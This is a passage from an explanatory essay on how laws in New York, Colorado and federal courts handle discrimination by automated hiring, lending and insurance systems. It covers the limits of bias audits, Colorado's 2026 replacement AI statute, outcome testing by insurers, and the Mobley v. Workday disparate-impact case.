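The state comptroller, New York's public auditor, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city's telephone helpline also misdirected three-quarters of the staff's test calls about hiring tools. Relying on complaints is a poor way to enforce this law because candidates can't complain about tools they don't know exist.

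### Criticisms of bias audits, and the replies

Even an honest audit can miss bias. The New York audits leave out age and disability, and they compare groups by the ratio of their pass rates, which can make a large difference in rejection rates look small. Suppose a tool passes 96% of White candidates and 80% of Black candidates. The impact ratio is 0.83, above the four-fifths mark, but the tool rejects Black candidates at five times the rate of White candidates (20% compared with 4%).

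The city lets employers that use the same tool rely on one audit of their combined records, as long as each has contributed its own. Combining the records can hide a problem at one employer. In this invented example, one of two employers has a serious problem.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Employer B | 150 of 500 | 160 of 500 | 1.07 |
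| Combined | 190 of 600 | 180 of 600 | 0.95 |

Employer A could publish the combined figure, 0.95, although it selects women at half the rate of men.

Data may also be missing, because many candidates don't state their race and the city does not let auditors guess it. If the people who decline to answer do better or worse than the rest, the ratio will be wrong, and nobody can tell by how much. The ratio also covers only people who applied, so a company whose advertisements reach few women could still have a ratio of 1.

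Critics also say that the industry has too much control over audits. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* and concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a hiring tool, and that vague terms had left auditors, software vendors and employers to work out what the law meant in practice. Auditors had trouble getting data and disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The employer or the vendor usually pays the auditor, who therefore has some reason to please them.

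Defenders of audits can reply that most of these are faults of one law. A city could add age and disability, require figures for each employer, make every employer declare its tools, and let a regulator choose the auditor. Companies also pay the firms that audit their accounts, yet few people think those audits should stop. The method itself exposed the bias in the hospital score, Amsterdam's model and the hiring models.

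Nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. Employers with bad results may have kept quiet, or some may have fixed or dropped their tools before publishing. The second would be a success for the law, but the public figures are not enough to tell which happened. Amsterdam's audit had a clear effect because an alderman received the results and could stop the pilot. New York's law gives nobody that role, so an employer with a low ratio might reconsider a job requirement or where it advertises, but only if it chooses to or if the published figure helps someone sue.

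### What Colorado removed from its AI law

Colorado tried to go further with its 2024 AI act. The act required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination, as IAPP's *The Colorado AI Act* describes, and organisations that used such systems had a similar duty. Those organisations also had to assess each system's impact every year and tell the state attorney general within 90 days of discovering that it had discriminated, according to an analysis for the New Mexico Legislature. They could not have met these duties without checking how their decisions affected different groups.

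The act never took effect. Lawmakers postponed it until June 2026, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged it in court. A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), shows that senators introduced a replacement on 1 May and gave it final approval by 34 votes to 1 on 12 May. The governor signed it two days later.

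The replacement, SB 26-189, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. It drops the duty of reasonable care, the impact assessments and the compulsory risk-management programmes, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* notes. The text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* also contains no duty to report discrimination. It requires an organisation to:

- tell people that it uses an automated system in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing;
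- send anyone who gets an unfavourable result a plain-language description of the decision and the system's part in it, within 30 days;
- tell that person how to correct wrong data;
- offer a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The 2024 act already required organisations to state the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision and to offer correction and appeal, so explanation did not replace the duty of care. The legislature removed the duties that would have made organisations look for discrimination, and what remained was mostly explanation. The new statute also weakens the explanation requirement, since it calls for a description of the system's role and does not mention principal reasons.

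The attorney general's rules may restore some of the detail. The August draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would require specific principal reasons and would not accept "internal standards" as a reason. An organisation that relied on a score would have to disclose it. In one example, a tenant must pay a larger deposit because a model rated the risk of property damage at 82 out of 100, and the landlord must disclose that score and name the data behind it. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, concluded that employers could not use a hiring tool whose vendor cannot supply the principal reasons for each result. If the final rules keep this provision, it would be one of the strongest explanation requirements in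 the country and would push employers towards simpler tools, as Regulation B did with lenders.

The department revised the draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objected that parts of the new version still went beyond the statute and asked for at least a year to comply. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, asked for stronger rules. In *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in May that xAI's lawsuit might delay the law. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected it to start on 1 January (*A view from DC*, 2026).

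The best part of the new statute may be its definition of human review. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overrule the decision, must consider the underlying evidence, and may not simply default to the system's output. Underlying evidence, such as a tenancy agreement, is more likely to reveal a mistake than an explanation of the model is. The narrower right to correction covers facts but not scores, predictions or opinions, so the lender's applicant could correct the number of years at her address but could not demand a different weight for it.

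Some of the systems that have done the most harm would fall largely outside the statute. A hospital that used the cost-based health score would owe its patients only a general notice that it uses advanced technology. The statute also excludes fraud-prevention technology, and a welfare office might argue that this exclusion covers a model like Smart Check. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must usually give an organisation 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one person's time.

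California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. They go further by generally requiring a business to let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to someone who can overturn the result. But Zweifel-Keegan points out that they apply only where a system substantially replaces human judgement, whereas Colorado's law also covers systems that assist it.

### Testing what insurers charge

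Colorado kept a different kind of law for insurance, SB 21-169, passed in 2021. It covers insurers that use outside data about customers, such as credit information, or models built on it. A practice is unfair discrimination under this law if the data or model correlates with race, sex or another protected characteristic and leads to disproportionately bad results for a group, beyond what the insurer's costs and losses reasonably justify. The 2026 act treats insurers subject to this law as compliant in their insurance business.

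Insurers must explain to the state's Division of Insurance how they use such data, but the explanation can be quite general. *Five policy uses* reports that the division oversees hundreds of insurers with a small staff and probably lacks the resources to judge from technical explanations whether a model discriminates. The division therefore chose early to concentrate on testing outcomes.

Insurers seldom ask customers about race, so the testing starts with an estimate. A method called BISG combines a person's surname with where they live. With two groups, it works like this:

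odds that a customer is Black = odds for that surname × how many times likelier Black people are than White people to live in that area

Suppose half the people with a customer's surname are Black and half are White, so the odds that the customer is Black are 1 to 1. If Black people are three times as likely as White people to live in the customer's neighbourhood, the odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The insurer can count this customer as three-quarters of a Black customer and a quarter of a White one, and compare average prices. The method is too rough to classify one person, and it is less accurate in mixed neighbourhoods, but across thousands of customers it can reveal a price gap that the insurer would otherwise lack the data to find. New York's ban on guessing avoids these errors, but it leaves auditors unable to assess how candidates who don't answer are treated.

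Researchers have shown that an explanation can easily hide discrimination, which strengthens the case for testing real outcomes. Insurers often present regulators with partial dependence plots, graphs of how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To plot the point for age 18, the software sets every customer's age to 18, leaves their other details alone and averages the predictions. This creates impossible customers, such as 18-year-olds with 30 years of driving experience. In an article for the Wharton School, Huang and Hooker explain that a company could exploit this by adjusting the model to make unusually low predictions for the impossible customers, which would cancel out high predictions for real young drivers. The graph would look neutral, but the predictions for real customers would hardly change.

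Their research shows that this can happen, not that any insurer has done it. A regulator could use other explanation methods that are harder to fool in this way. Still, Huang and Hooker mainly advise looking at how the model affects actual groups of customers, and using the graphs as a reason to ask further questions rather than as proof.

The law keeps what insurers tell the division confidential, so outsiders depend on the regulator to notice a problem. Its definition of unfairness also largely allows accurate proxies. If drivers in a poor district have more accidents because its roads are badly lit, an insurer can charge them more as long as the difference matches its losses. The law can change a price that exceeds those losses, but it doesn't address the street lighting, which is the city's responsibility.

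### Liability without opening the model

American discrimination law can reach further into an organisation than any of these statutes. It covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages a protected group. In an employment case based on disparate impact, the applicant first identifies a practice and shows that it disproportionately excludes one group. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that does less harm.

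None of this requires anyone to explain a model's calculations. Under federal law, applicants normally have to identify which element of a hiring process caused the disparity. If they show that the elements can't be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice, in which case the employer can't use its opacity as a defence.

The employer that wanted ten unbroken years in the industry interviewed women at half the rate of men, an impact ratio of 0.5. A court could ask why the job needs that much unbroken experience, and the employer might have to accept less. That would change a rule the employer chose before any software was involved.

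The leading test of how this applies to AI is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday in 2023 (WFTV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says its screening tools kept him out of more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026). Workday answered that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, federal judge Rita Lin dismissed the intentional-discrimination claim but let the disparate-impact claims continue, because employers had allegedly handed part of their traditional role to Workday, which could make it their agent. One rejection had reached Mobley at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. The timing suggested that the decision was automated, and Mobley did not have to explain how the software worked.

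In May 2025 Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Workday said in its filings that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue, so the group could be enormous.

In the same case against Workday, Judge Lin ruled on 22 June 2026 that California's discrimination law can apply even when both the applicant and the job are outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also kept alive a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. These rulings decide only which claims may proceed, and the court had not yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

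Workday calls the claims false and says its technology uses only qualifications, not protected traits. That would be a good answer to a charge of intentional discrimination but a weaker one to a disparate-impact claim, because a gap in employment can count against people who were ill even if the software has no data on the illness.

The liability provisions of Colorado's new act fit this approach better than its notice requirements do. They confirm that both developers and users of a system can be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws, and divide liability between them according to fault. They also void contract terms that would shift the cost of one company's discrimination to the other. Developers therefore have some reason to test their products, even though the act no longer requires them to.

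But liability is slow and uneven. Mobley's case was still at an early stage more than three years after he filed it. Few similar suits exist, partly because applicants often don't know that an employer used AI. Notices like those New York and Colorado require could help. An executive order of April 2025 also directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, which leaves more of the enforcement to states and private lawyers.

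A court can also order only the parties before it to make changes. It could make the employer drop the ten-year rule and pay lost wages to women who would have got the job. But it could not make their previous employers promote them, or provide the childcare that would have spared them a career break.
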